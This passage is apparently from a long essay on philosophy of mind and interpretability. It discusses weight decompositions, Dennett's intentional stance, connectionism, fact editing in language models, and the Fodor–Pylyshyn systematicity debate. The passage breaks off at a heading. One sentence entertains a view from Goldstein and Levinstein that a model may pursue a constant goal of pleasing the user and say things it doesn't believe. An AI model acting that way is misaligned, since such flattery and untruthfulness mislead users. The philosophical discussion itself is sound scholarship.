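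They compared the two methods on single matrices from three models, using intruder detection, where guessing scores 0.20. On Qwen-3-8B, their pieces scored 0.57 and Bushnaq and colleagues' scored 0.22. On GPT-2 small, the scores were 0.68 and 0.37. Their pieces don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand removal in any combination. They dropped both conditions because the conditions had mixed or harmful effects. The new pieces are easier to label, but there is less reason to think they together make up the network.

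The units could also be single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each weight does, without choosing a behaviour first, in transformers whose weights are mostly zero. In an ordinary dense matrix like the one above, each weight belongs to both rules.

### What a label on a weight describes

One query piece in the four-layer model is strongly active on linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it mostly matters when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". In "he was excited", it is active but makes no difference to the output. This is because a query affects attention only if it matches a key, and the matching key pieces respond to "it", "there" and "here". We could call the piece a linking-verb detector, based on what activates it, or we could label it by when it matters or by what it does, which is to help the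 model look back for an "it" or a "there". It does this imprecisely, and sometimes matches an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Cao and colleagues tested whether a piece's effect has the same meaning as the inputs that activate it. For each piece, they found the latent it affected most in a separately trained sparse autoencoder, and a language model rated how similar that latent was in meaning to the piece's inputs, on a scale from 1 to 3. Their pieces scored 0.30 to 1.02 points above random pairs, depending on the model, while those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored between 0.02 below and 0.31 above. I'm not sure a high score is always good. A piece that reads "numpy" and writes "np" is useful because the two differ. Cao and colleagues give a milder example from GPT-2, where one piece responds to names such as NBC and Fox and passes its output to another that writes to features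 for news in general.

On a purely informational theory, a piece of the weights can't represent anything about the current input. The piece R is the same for every input X, so its entropy H(R) and the information I(R; X) are both zero. The score v · x varies with the input, but it is an activation. Use theories, which already had trouble with facts stored in the weights, would give the piece a function rather than content, as part of the machinery that uses a representation.

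A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post argues that we could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Similarly, the two-by-two matrix would work the same way if (3, 4) stood for "invoice" instead of "cats". We would know what each piece does, but we would need another source to learn what its inputs and outputs represent.

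Teleosemantics suits stored facts better. By its standard, there is a good case that the numpy piece has content, because it stores something that can be right or wrong. After the swap, the weights contain a mistake about what programmers write, even when no one is asking about Python. The pair of pieces that attends to recent tokens can work well or badly, but it doesn't seem to be about anything.

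## Overall behaviour as the bearer of meaning

Some philosophers hold that meaning belongs to the whole pattern of what a system does and would do. On this view, the parts inside have meaning only because they contribute to that pattern, or have none at all. For example, after researchers swapped two Python abbreviations in a model's weights, the model tended to write the wrong one whenever someone imported either library. These philosophers would say that this tendency is the mistake, and that there is no need to look for it in the weights.

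### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, a strategy he called the intentional stance. For example, we can predict a chess computer's next move without knowing anything about its program by assuming that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move.

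In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe the corresponding theory of belief, interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them. Its internal states aren't directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

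Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. She may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want some shade. Her action fits either pair, so we can't work out the belief without knowing the desire. Evidence about her desires comes from her other actions, which depend on further beliefs. Philosophers call this holism, meaning that content belongs first to the whole set of beliefs and desires, and to a single belief only as a member of the set. The structural theory of content was also holistic, but about a system's internal states, whereas interpretationists require the set as a whole to fit the system's behaviour.

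### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers the worry that beliefs are a convenient fiction with a test for whether a pattern is real. A pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than a bit-by-bit one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. He then made versions with different numbers of random errors. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can also send "five bars" and a list of exceptions. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, the most efficient list takes about 73 bits. If 25 per cent are wrong, it takes about 730, which is still a saving. At 50 per cent it takes all 900, so describing the frame as bars saves nothing and the pattern is no longer there.

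Dennett applies the same idea to behaviour, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule, based on each cell's current state and how many of its neighbours are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. Predicting its next move from the rule would require updating every cell through a huge number of steps. Someone who treats the grid as a chess player only has to find a good move. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, but it takes so much less work that the chess-playing pattern is real by Dennett's standard.

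Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, like sentences in an internal language. Dennett disagrees. We might predict a chess player's moves by saying that she thinks she should get her queen out early. This could be true even if her brain contains no statement of this rule, just as a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Dennett thinks that beliefs can still play a causal role. If a "Free Lunch" sign draws more people to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, what readers in each city take the sign to mean explains the difference better than the colour of its letters.

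However, two people could interpret the same behaviour differently and predict it equally well. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who ascribe different beliefs to Ella. They sometimes make different predictions, for instance about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each treats his own failures as noise. If they predict equally well in the long run, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact settles which beliefs she really has. Donald Davidson, who also ties belief to interpretation, compares rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are different scales for the same temperatures. Dennett's position is more radical because his rival interpretations can lead to conflicting predictions. Applied to a language model, it implies that two conflicting accounts of the model's beliefs could be equally correct, and that examining its activations might not decide between them.

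### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether it does. Connectionism models the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs, like witches, do not exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes their argument as the most widely debated one from connectionism to eliminativism.

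The first premise is that we ordinarily assume people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, and that a belief can play a part in one conclusion and not in another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude the butler is lying, and we assume there is usually a fact about which one did.

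The second premise is that some networks have nothing that fits this description. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, which was above 0.9 for true statements and below 0.1 for false ones. It also judged correctly that cats have legs, although this wasn't in its training data. Every answer depended on many weights, and each weight affected many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur contributed to a particular answer.

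Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of it corresponded to the new fact. Countless other networks could store "Dogs have fur", and they thought that these would have nothing relevant in common at the level of weights and neurons. Dennett could accept all of this and still hold that beliefs exist, because for him a belief is a pattern in what a system does, and these networks all give the right answer about dogs.

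### Changing one fact at a time

The weak step in the argument is from shared weights to inseparable information. In the two-by-two matrix that had one rule for "cats" and another for "dogs", every weight served both rules, yet removing one rule left the other intact. Separate edits are also possible when the inputs overlap. Suppose that a matrix W stores two facts. The vector k₁ = (1, 0) retrieves one and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) retrieves the other. To add a vector u to what k₁ retrieves, we can use b = (1, −0.75) and replace W with

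W′ = W + ubᵀ

The dot product of b with k₁ is 1, and its dot product with k₂ is 0. Therefore

W′k₁ = Wk₁ + u

W′k₂ = Wk₂

This edit can change all four weights while changing only one fact. With a third fact, changing one would affect at least one of the others, because in two dimensions no nonzero b is perpendicular to two vectors that point in different directions. Superposition therefore sometimes makes it impossible to edit one fact without affecting others, though the side effects may be small in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

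Real models allow fairly clean edits. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited an MLP block in an older GPT model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to differently worded prompts, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Swapping the Python abbreviations also had few side effects.

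Ramsey and colleagues also wanted beliefs to be active on some occasions and not on others. They considered whether a belief could be a pattern of activation, such as the four numbers that Network A's hidden neurons produce for "Dogs have fur". But these patterns come and go, whereas people believe that kangaroos are marsupials even when they aren't thinking about it. Dispositions to produce such patterns last longer, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that a network's dispositions are inseparable from one another.

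A component of a network's weights is always present, but it matters only for certain inputs. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, only a small share of the components mattered at a typical token. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a particular component contributed to an answer, although the supposedly unused ones also have some influence.

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a hidden, separable encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but left it to critics to show that one was likely. There is now good evidence of one for some facts in some models. Comparing Networks A and B was a poor way to look for one, because two networks trained from different random weights can differ throughout even if they learn the same facts. But separable parts don't have to correspond to beliefs. Network A may have no separate record that cats have legs, since it generalised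 this from other statements.

### Same behaviour, different process

A different objection to behavioural views is that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it.

Block's example is a machine that can hold a conversation for an hour. It stores a list of all possible conversations of that length in which one side always responds sensibly. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts the same way and gives the next response from it. It could discuss "cats chase dogs" as well as anyone, but it only looks up responses. If this machine understands nothing, then the right behaviour isn't enough for understanding.

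A behaviourist can reply that the machine doesn't really behave like a person, because it has nothing to say after an hour, and a system's behaviour includes how it would respond to untried inputs. With a longer list, the machine would just run out of responses later. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, similarly argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

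There is also the practical reply that the list wouldn't fit in the universe. If the person could type any 30 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10⁹⁰ possibilities, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner point out that language models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that isn't in their training data. Block could answer that his claim is about what intelligence is, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine.

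Ruling out a look-up table still leaves many other possibilities. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two methods that small networks learn when trained on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Both methods place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock.

- **Clock:** the network adds the angles. Starting at 8 and going round another six hours leads to 2.
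- **Pizza:** the network averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. For 11 + 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 1, and twice 1 is also 2. So a midpoint towards either 1 or 7 means that the answer is 2.

The pizza method has trouble with 10 + 4. On the circle, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

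Similar networks can learn different methods. The method a network tends to learn changes abruptly as researchers vary its width or how strongly it uses attention. Many networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one network can use both methods, and proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions.

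The behaviourist can't appeal to untried inputs here, because 12 numbers give only 144 questions and either method can answer them all correctly. Both networks give the same answers, so arguably both know that 8 + 6 = 2. But we can't tell from a list of correct answers whether a particular internal state represents the sum or a midpoint, or what would happen if someone changed that state.

### Tacit knowledge

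Budding looks for a middle position between requiring a system to contain an explicit rule and requiring only that its behaviour fit the rule. The same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might rely on the shape of the ears or the pupils. Budding adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's account, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if its internal processing has a matching causal structure.

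Two networks can give the same answers about landmarks even if only one of them has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. The network without it has memorised an answer for each wording of each question, so changing one memorised answer affects only that wording. The network with tacit knowledge handles every question about the tower through one shared mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, and has another for the Brandenburg Gate. Changing the tower mechanism changes all the answers about the tower but none about the Brandenburg Gate.

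Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet this standard. He thought that inputs with the same meaning must share an identical property that sends them to the same mechanism, but a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that similar representations are enough, because the model can process them in similar ways. The Eiffel Tower experiment supports this, since an edit made with one prompt also changed the answers to paraphrases.

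Budding considers this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to paraphrases, and others changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues also found that editing other places in the model worked about as well as editing the place where the fact seemed to be stored. A successful edit may therefore override a mechanism elsewhere in the model without changing it.

Behaviour is important to tacit knowledge because we identify a common factor by the group of questions and answers it explains. Budding follows Davies in not requiring the factor to have its own meaning. If the factor does represent the tower's location, that meaning arguably derives from the answers it helps to produce.

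### Beliefs and stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein would credit a language model with beliefs and desires only if it had internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think models clearly have internal representations, partly because of the Othello-GPT experiments, but leave open whether models have such dispositions.

There is some evidence of stable dispositions in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the other role. Coding agents are a more impressive example. They break a task into steps, write code, run tests and try again when something fails. An agent's beliefs about the code and its goals are a natural explanation for this behaviour, although those goals come from the user's instructions and the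 agent may start each session with no memory of the last. Its training and instructions may also have given it a loose mix of tendencies rather than a single set of goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. If a small change in wording can reverse a model's answer, it is hard to say that the model ever had a belief. They offer two possible responses. One is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. The other is that a single agent has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

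The same transcripts could fit both of these explanations, as well as the view that the model has no beliefs. More prompts might help, but an interpretationist may eventually have to agree with Dennett that there is no further fact to find. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states can also look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this to make the question easier to answer, although the truth probes tried so far can detect other properties instead of truth.

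### Studying behaviour to find mechanisms

Williams and colleagues think it is misleading to present mechanistic interpretability as an alternative to studying behaviour, as researchers often do. Ablation and patching rely on behaviour, since researchers judge the results by the model's output. Before running these experiments, researchers also need to know what the model does, including its odd mistakes, to decide what needs explaining. Careful tests of behaviour can also rule out some mechanisms before anyone examines the model's internals.

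A model that matches each verb to the nearest noun will get "the keys are" right but will write "the keys to the cabinet is". Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where subjects and verbs were adjacent. The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated them, so they must have learned more than a rule about neighbouring words.

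Even the two methods of clock arithmetic can affect a network's output differently. When two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so a network that averages them tends to give the right answer a lower score. Adding the angles doesn't lower the score in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* uses this difference to help tell the methods apart. Someone who checked only whether the answers were right, and not their scores, would miss it.

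## Compositionality and the case for meaningful parts

Someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from such patterns in behaviour that thoughts consist of parts with their own meanings, much as sentences consist of words. They were criticising connectionism, which they thought had no place for such parts. If they were right, a system that understands both sentences must contain something that stands for the girl in each of them.

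### Three different properties

The argument relies on three properties that are easy to run together. *Compositionality* is the principle that the meanings of the parts of a complex expression, and the way they are combined, determine the meaning of the whole. In the mathematical version, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe as a structure-preserving map from syntax to meaning, every way σ of combining expressions has a matching operation f on their meanings:

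μ(σ(e₁, …, eₙ)) = f(μ(e₁), …, μ(eₙ))

Here μ(e) is the meaning of e. If "brown" means the set of brown things and "cow" means the set of cows, then f returns the things in both sets, so every brown cow is brown. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a word must make roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. Idioms break this rule, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

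*Productivity* is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of expressions with a finite stock of words and rules, ignoring limits on memory and time. *Systematicity* is a connection between abilities, so that anyone who can understand or think one thing can also understand or think certain related things.

A language can have some of these properties without the others, as three invented languages show.

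| Language | Compositional | Productive | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names and ten predicates, which combine freely | yes | no | yes |
| "John loves Mary", plus "John thinks that" before any sentence | yes | yes | no |
| A phrase book, learned by heart, that prints each sentence beside its reversal | no | no | yes |

The second language has infinitely many sentences, but "Mary loves John" isn't one of them. In the third, learners always pick up sentences in pairs, although the words have no meanings of their own. Only a printing custom connects the sentences in each pair, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had a less accidental connection in mind.

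The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with 100 sentences, which *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses to separate a claim about a language from a claim about its speakers. A speaker could understand every sentence either by knowing 20 words and a rule for combining them or by having memorised 100 separate meanings. To tell which, Evans proposed teaching the speaker a new sentence, Fz, in which only the name z is unfamiliar, and checking whether the speaker now understands Gz and Hz too. Only a speaker who knows the rule should understand them.

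### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two mental representations have the same parts, with about the same meanings, in different arrangements, and that mental processes are sensitive to the arrangement.
3. Neural networks have no such parts and no such processes, unless they implement a symbol system.

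So networks either fail to explain thought or explain only how a brain might run a symbol system.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a person can learn any page of a phrase book without learning the others, but nobody knows their native language this way. They expect animals' abilities to be connected too, which they call an empirical bet. They would find it odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

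Fodor and Pylyshyn could have argued from productivity instead, but connectionists denied that human thought is productive. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland noted that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people have no trouble with phrases like "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which suggests that only some kinds of nesting overload memory. They avoided this dispute by arguing from systematicity, which doesn't depend on what people could do with unlimited memory.

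The second premise requires what philosophers now call classical constituents. X is a classical constituent of Y if what X means is part of what Y means, and X is present whenever Y is. The written formula "A&B" has "A" as a classical constituent because the letter is there on the page. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a machine that writes formulas on a tape and follows the rule that when something of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The rule turns "A&B" into "A", and "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)". They take the comparison with the mind literally, holding that the parts of a thought must correspond to physical structures in the brain and that those structures must cause the next thought.

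### First horn: no constituents

A simple network can infer "A" from "A&B" with one node for each and a connection between them. But the "A&B" node doesn't contain the "A" node. The "&" appears only in the label, and relabelling the nodes wouldn't change how the network runs. To infer "C" from "C&D", the network would need another connection, and having the first connection doesn't make the second more likely to exist. A network could therefore represent that John loves the girl without being able to represent that the girl loves John.

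Using many neurons for each representation doesn't by itself give the representation constituents, which Fodor and Pylyshyn insist must be parts with their own meanings. In the toy layer where "cats" was (3, 4), the vector has two parts, but neither the 3 nor the 4 means anything.

They also consider lists of features. If the features are just "John", "loves" and "the girl", then both sentences get the same list. One could use "John as the lover" and "the girl as the beloved" instead, but if these are basic features, "John as the lover" is no more related to "John as the beloved" than to "has a handle". This remains a problem for anyone who takes features as the units of a language model. A dictionary might well contain one latent for cats that chase and another for cats that are chased. Even if both had excellent labels, we still wouldn't know why a model that has one also has the other.

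### Second horn: mere implementation

A connectionist can accept constituents and build a network that has them. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object, but they think such a network belongs to the study of hardware. The VAX, a popular computer of the time, was also a network of simple elements that switch on past a threshold, and nobody studied its circuits to learn how a program reasons. Similarly, they say, people who model molecules don't claim to have a new theory of geology without rocks or rivers.

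Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, thinks this horn of the dilemma is much less of a problem than it looks. He imagines two behaviourists who tell the first cognitive scientists that they must either ignore conditioning, and so have a defective theory, or explain it, and so merely implement behaviourism. Their mistake is to assume that conditioning is all there is to the mind. Compositionality isn't all there is either, so networks might implement a symbol system for sentence structure and still offer a new theory of perception, memory and judgements of similarity.

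Chalmers also finds a flaw in the other half of the argument. The case against networks starts with networks that use one node per concept and extends to distributed ones with little further argument. It makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems, so if it worked, it would show that these can't have constituents either, which everyone agrees is false. He compares it to a proof that life could not have arisen on any planet, followed by a note that Earth is an exception. Whatever exempts implementations might exempt other networks too. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that their argument rests mainly on the second premise, which says what any systematic mind needs, whatever it is made of, so that premise is the one to examine.

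### Constituents of another kind

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, replied that distributed representations do have constituents, but not the kind found in written formulas. Subtracting the activation vector for a can without coffee from the vector for a can with coffee leaves a vector that represents coffee. The same subtraction for a tree with and without coffee gives a different vector, presumably because the coffee in a can is ground and the coffee on a tree is still in the berry. On this view, a constituent is a family of similar vectors, and which one occurs depends on the context.

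Constituents then explain less than they were supposed to. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, shared parts relate two thoughts only to the extent that the parts keep their meanings. But they required only that a part make approximately the same contribution to each thought, so a vector for "girl" that changed a little between the two sentences would presumably be enough. Smolensky later proposed an exact scheme, which multiplies a vector for each item by a vector for its role and adds the results.

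In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, Tim van Gelder (1989) asks what it takes for a representation to have parts and distinguishes two ways of combining them. In *concatenative* composition, every instance of the whole literally contains an instance of each part, as "A&B" contains "A". *Functional* composition requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from its parts and getting the parts back.

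His example is a numbering scheme of the kind that the logician Kurt Gödel used. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the statement P has the number 5. We can then encode "not P" by using these numbers as powers of the first two primes:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Anyone can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3, but neither is part of the written numeral. Van Gelder remarks that a written 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" does.

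Several networks of the time worked like this, including Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, which learns to compress several vectors into one and unpack them again. The compressed vector has no visible part for each item. Van Gelder summed up the connectionist view as "representations of structure need not be structured representations". Such vectors still have some structure, since those for sentences with similar grammar end up near one another, and later processing could use this. Van Gelder admitted in 1989 that connectionists had scarcely begun to show how.

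### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

A classicist could object that a network has to unpack such a vector and then work on the parts, which is just what a symbol system does. Even Gödel's numbers show that unpacking isn't always necessary. If the statement Q has the number 6, we can turn "not P" into "not Q" by multiplying 1944 by 3, which gives 5832, or 2³ × 3⁶. This replaces the second part and keeps the first without identifying either.

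In 1990 Chalmers tested whether a network could learn something similar. Five names and five verbs gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". A memory of Pollack's type learned to encode each of the 250 sentences as a vector of 13 numbers. A second network then learned to turn the vectors for 75 active sentences into the vectors for their passive versions. When it was given the vectors for the other 50 active sentences, every output decoded to the right passive sentence. Turning passive sentences into active ones worked equally well.

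Chalmers concludes that the second network is sensitive to sentence structure and isn't following a symbolic procedure. Memorising the 75 training pairs would not have helped it with the other 50. The test was fairly easy, though, because the encoder had already been trained on all 250 sentences, so the 50 were new only to the second network. Also, with 75 training sentences drawn at random, every name had almost certainly appeared as both subject and object.

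Robert Hadley defined three levels of systematicity in 1994, and Vegner and colleagues adopted them. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words that have each appeared in the same positions before. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this with embedded clauses, and strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions where they have never appeared. People, for example, can learn a new noun as the object of a verb and immediately use it as a subject. Chalmers's network showed weak systematicity, on sentences of a single form.

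### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin (1991) reject Smolensky's account. They argue that classical constituents can cause things because they are present whenever the whole is, whereas the components of Smolensky's vectors are "imaginary" and so can't cause anything. The same argument applies to any part that can be recovered from a representation but isn't present in it.

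The complaint makes sense even for the vector (2.6, 0.8), which in an earlier example was the sum of 2 units of cat and 1 of happiness. The network contains the numbers 2.6 and 0.8, but not the 2. We could also write the vector as 2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), or as many other sums, and nothing in the vector marks one sum as the right one.

The next layer can, however, because a neuron with weights 1 and −0.75 recovers the 2, which is the amount of cat. If we raise the amount of cat to 3 and leave happiness alone, the vector becomes (3.6, 0.8) and the neuron's sum becomes 3. The neuron's response depends only on the amount of cat. Whether this makes the cat component a cause depends on whether a cause must be a separate object. Temperature isn't a separate object inside a kettle, but raising it makes the water boil. By that standard, the cat component can be a cause too, provided that something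 later in the network responds to it.

Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection doesn't depend on what counts as a cause. They argue that connectionists have to explain why minds are always systematic, and that building one systematic network doesn't explain this. One network might be able to represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent "b loves a", but somebody could wire another that can represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent some unrelated fact. If the architecture allows both, it doesn't explain why we only find minds of the first sort.

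Chalmers answers that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this as evidence against brains. Connectionists need to find a property that makes networks systematic, then show that normal development leads to networks with that property. In 1993, he thought they had done the first but not the second.

### Aizawa's objection

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa turned the demand for a guarantee against the classicists, by arguing that compositional representations don't guarantee systematicity either. The derivation that Fodor and Pylyshyn give for English shows why. Suppose that sentences have the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a verb. Then the grammar allows four sentences:

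- John loves the girl.
- The girl loves John.
- John loves John.
- The girl loves the girl.

This follows only because the grammar puts "John" and "the girl" in the same class. Suppose instead that the only subject it allows is "John" and the only object is "the girl". The one sentence it then allows, "John loves the girl", still has classical constituents, its words still have fixed meanings, and a machine can still apply rules to its form. But a mind that used this grammar could think that John loves the girl and not that the girl loves John.

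Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object phrases as different in structure. That is a good reason to think that people have a grammar with one class of noun phrases, but it doesn't follow from their having a grammar. The classicist therefore needs an extra assumption, as the connectionist does. One could still prefer the classical account because its extra assumption is simpler, since a grammar with one class of noun phrases is shorter than a grammar with two. But both explanations would still be incomplete, and in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed more for the classical account than greater simplicity.

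Philosophers never agreed on who had won the debate. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it unclear whether any of the proposed networks had met the challenge. Smolensky claimed that his vectors solved the problem in principle because they encode classical trees, but Fodor rejected this solution again in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that the 1988 argument fails but that its conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the challenge against critics who deny that thought is systematic.

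### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Much of this dispute is about a system's internal states, but most of the evidence comes from its behaviour. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish *behavioural* systematicity, which is success on new combinations, from *representational* systematicity, which is a property of the internal states. Researchers who build tests for neural networks often say they are taking up Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but measure only behaviour.

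Fodor and Pylyshyn need classical representational systematicity, because their conclusion is about the parts of thoughts and systematic behaviour is only their evidence for it. A connectionist who wants to refute them needs a network that both behaves systematically and lacks classical constituents. Today's language models write grammatical sentences and working programs, which Russin and colleagues list among the abilities that people thought required compositional processing. That is a serious problem for anyone who predicted that networks would never behave this way. But a classicist can reply that training has produced a symbol system inside the model, and no amount of systematic behaviour would show otherwise.

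A system can pass a behavioural test without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Psychologists used to test whether animals grasp the relation "same" by showing them a pair of matching shapes and letting them choose between another matching pair and a mixed one. Some animals succeeded by responding to how varied the items were, without comparing them. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a child who doesn't look for a hidden toy may not care about it. Vegner and colleagues add that one part of a network might have systematic representations that a later part distorts before they reach the output. They recommend looking inside the model whether it succeeds or fails.

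The evidence to look for depends on the kind of part. Finding that "John" has no fixed vector of its own is evidence against classical constituents, but it is compatible with functional composition, so it doesn't show that the representations lack structure.

### The part or the whole vector

When the parts are present in the whole, as in a written formula, the vehicles are easy to identify. The letter "A" is the vehicle for one content and "A&B" for another. When the parts can only be recovered from a vector, it is less clear whether anything smaller than the whole vector represents John.

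Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, illustrates the difficulty with a recoding of two bits. The bits record whether the cat is asleep and whether the dog is asleep. The obvious way to store them is in one memory cell each. Alternatively, the first cell could record whether exactly one of the animals is asleep, and the second whether the dog is asleep.

| Cat asleep | Dog asleep | First cell | Second cell |
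|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 |

A system could answer every question correctly with either scheme. In the second, though, no single cell represents the cat. The relation between the two cells carries the fact about the cat, so the system has to read both to retrieve it. If the dog wakes up while the cat stays asleep, both cells have to change.

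Wu argues that perfect performance on such a task requires functional parts, which the system can use and update as separate facts, but doesn't require each fact to have its own place in memory. Showing that it does would take further assumptions about storage and learning. For instance, each fact must have its own cell if each new fact changes only one bit and the order in which the facts arrive doesn't affect the final state. These results concern exact answers and idealised memory cells, which aren't neurons. They still show a gap in the argument from systematicity, because systematic behaviour may well require functional parts without requiring the physical parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

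If content is tied to use, then whether the part or the whole is the vehicle may depend on how later steps use the vector. If a later step responds only to the amount of cat in (2.6, 0.8), there is a good case that the cat component is a vehicle, although it has no neuron of its own. If every later step uses the whole vector without separating the cat from the rest, then the whole vector is the vehicle, and only the researcher who decodes it uses its parts.

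Chalmers's network may not belong in the second group, even though it has no separate stage that unpacks the sentence. The hidden layer of 13 neurons between its input and output might partly separate the lover from the beloved before the network puts them back together in the passive. A perfect score on 50 sentences doesn't rule this out, and Chalmers reports no analysis of what the hidden neurons compute.

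## Role-filler binding found in trained networks

A network that turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs are chased by cats" has to keep track of who is chasing. Adding up one vector for each word doesn't do this. If cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (1, 1) plus the same vector for the verb.

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and first raised it about the brain. Any system that represents a structure has to tie each item to its position. This applies to arithmetic and computer code as much as to language, since 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 also contain the same parts.

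Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because both sentences then add up to cats + dogs + subject + object. A network could instead tell them apart with a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as one for cats as the subject and an unrelated one for cats as the object. But 10,000 words and 50 grammatical positions would need 500,000 vectors, and nothing the network learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects.

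### Multiplying fillers by roles

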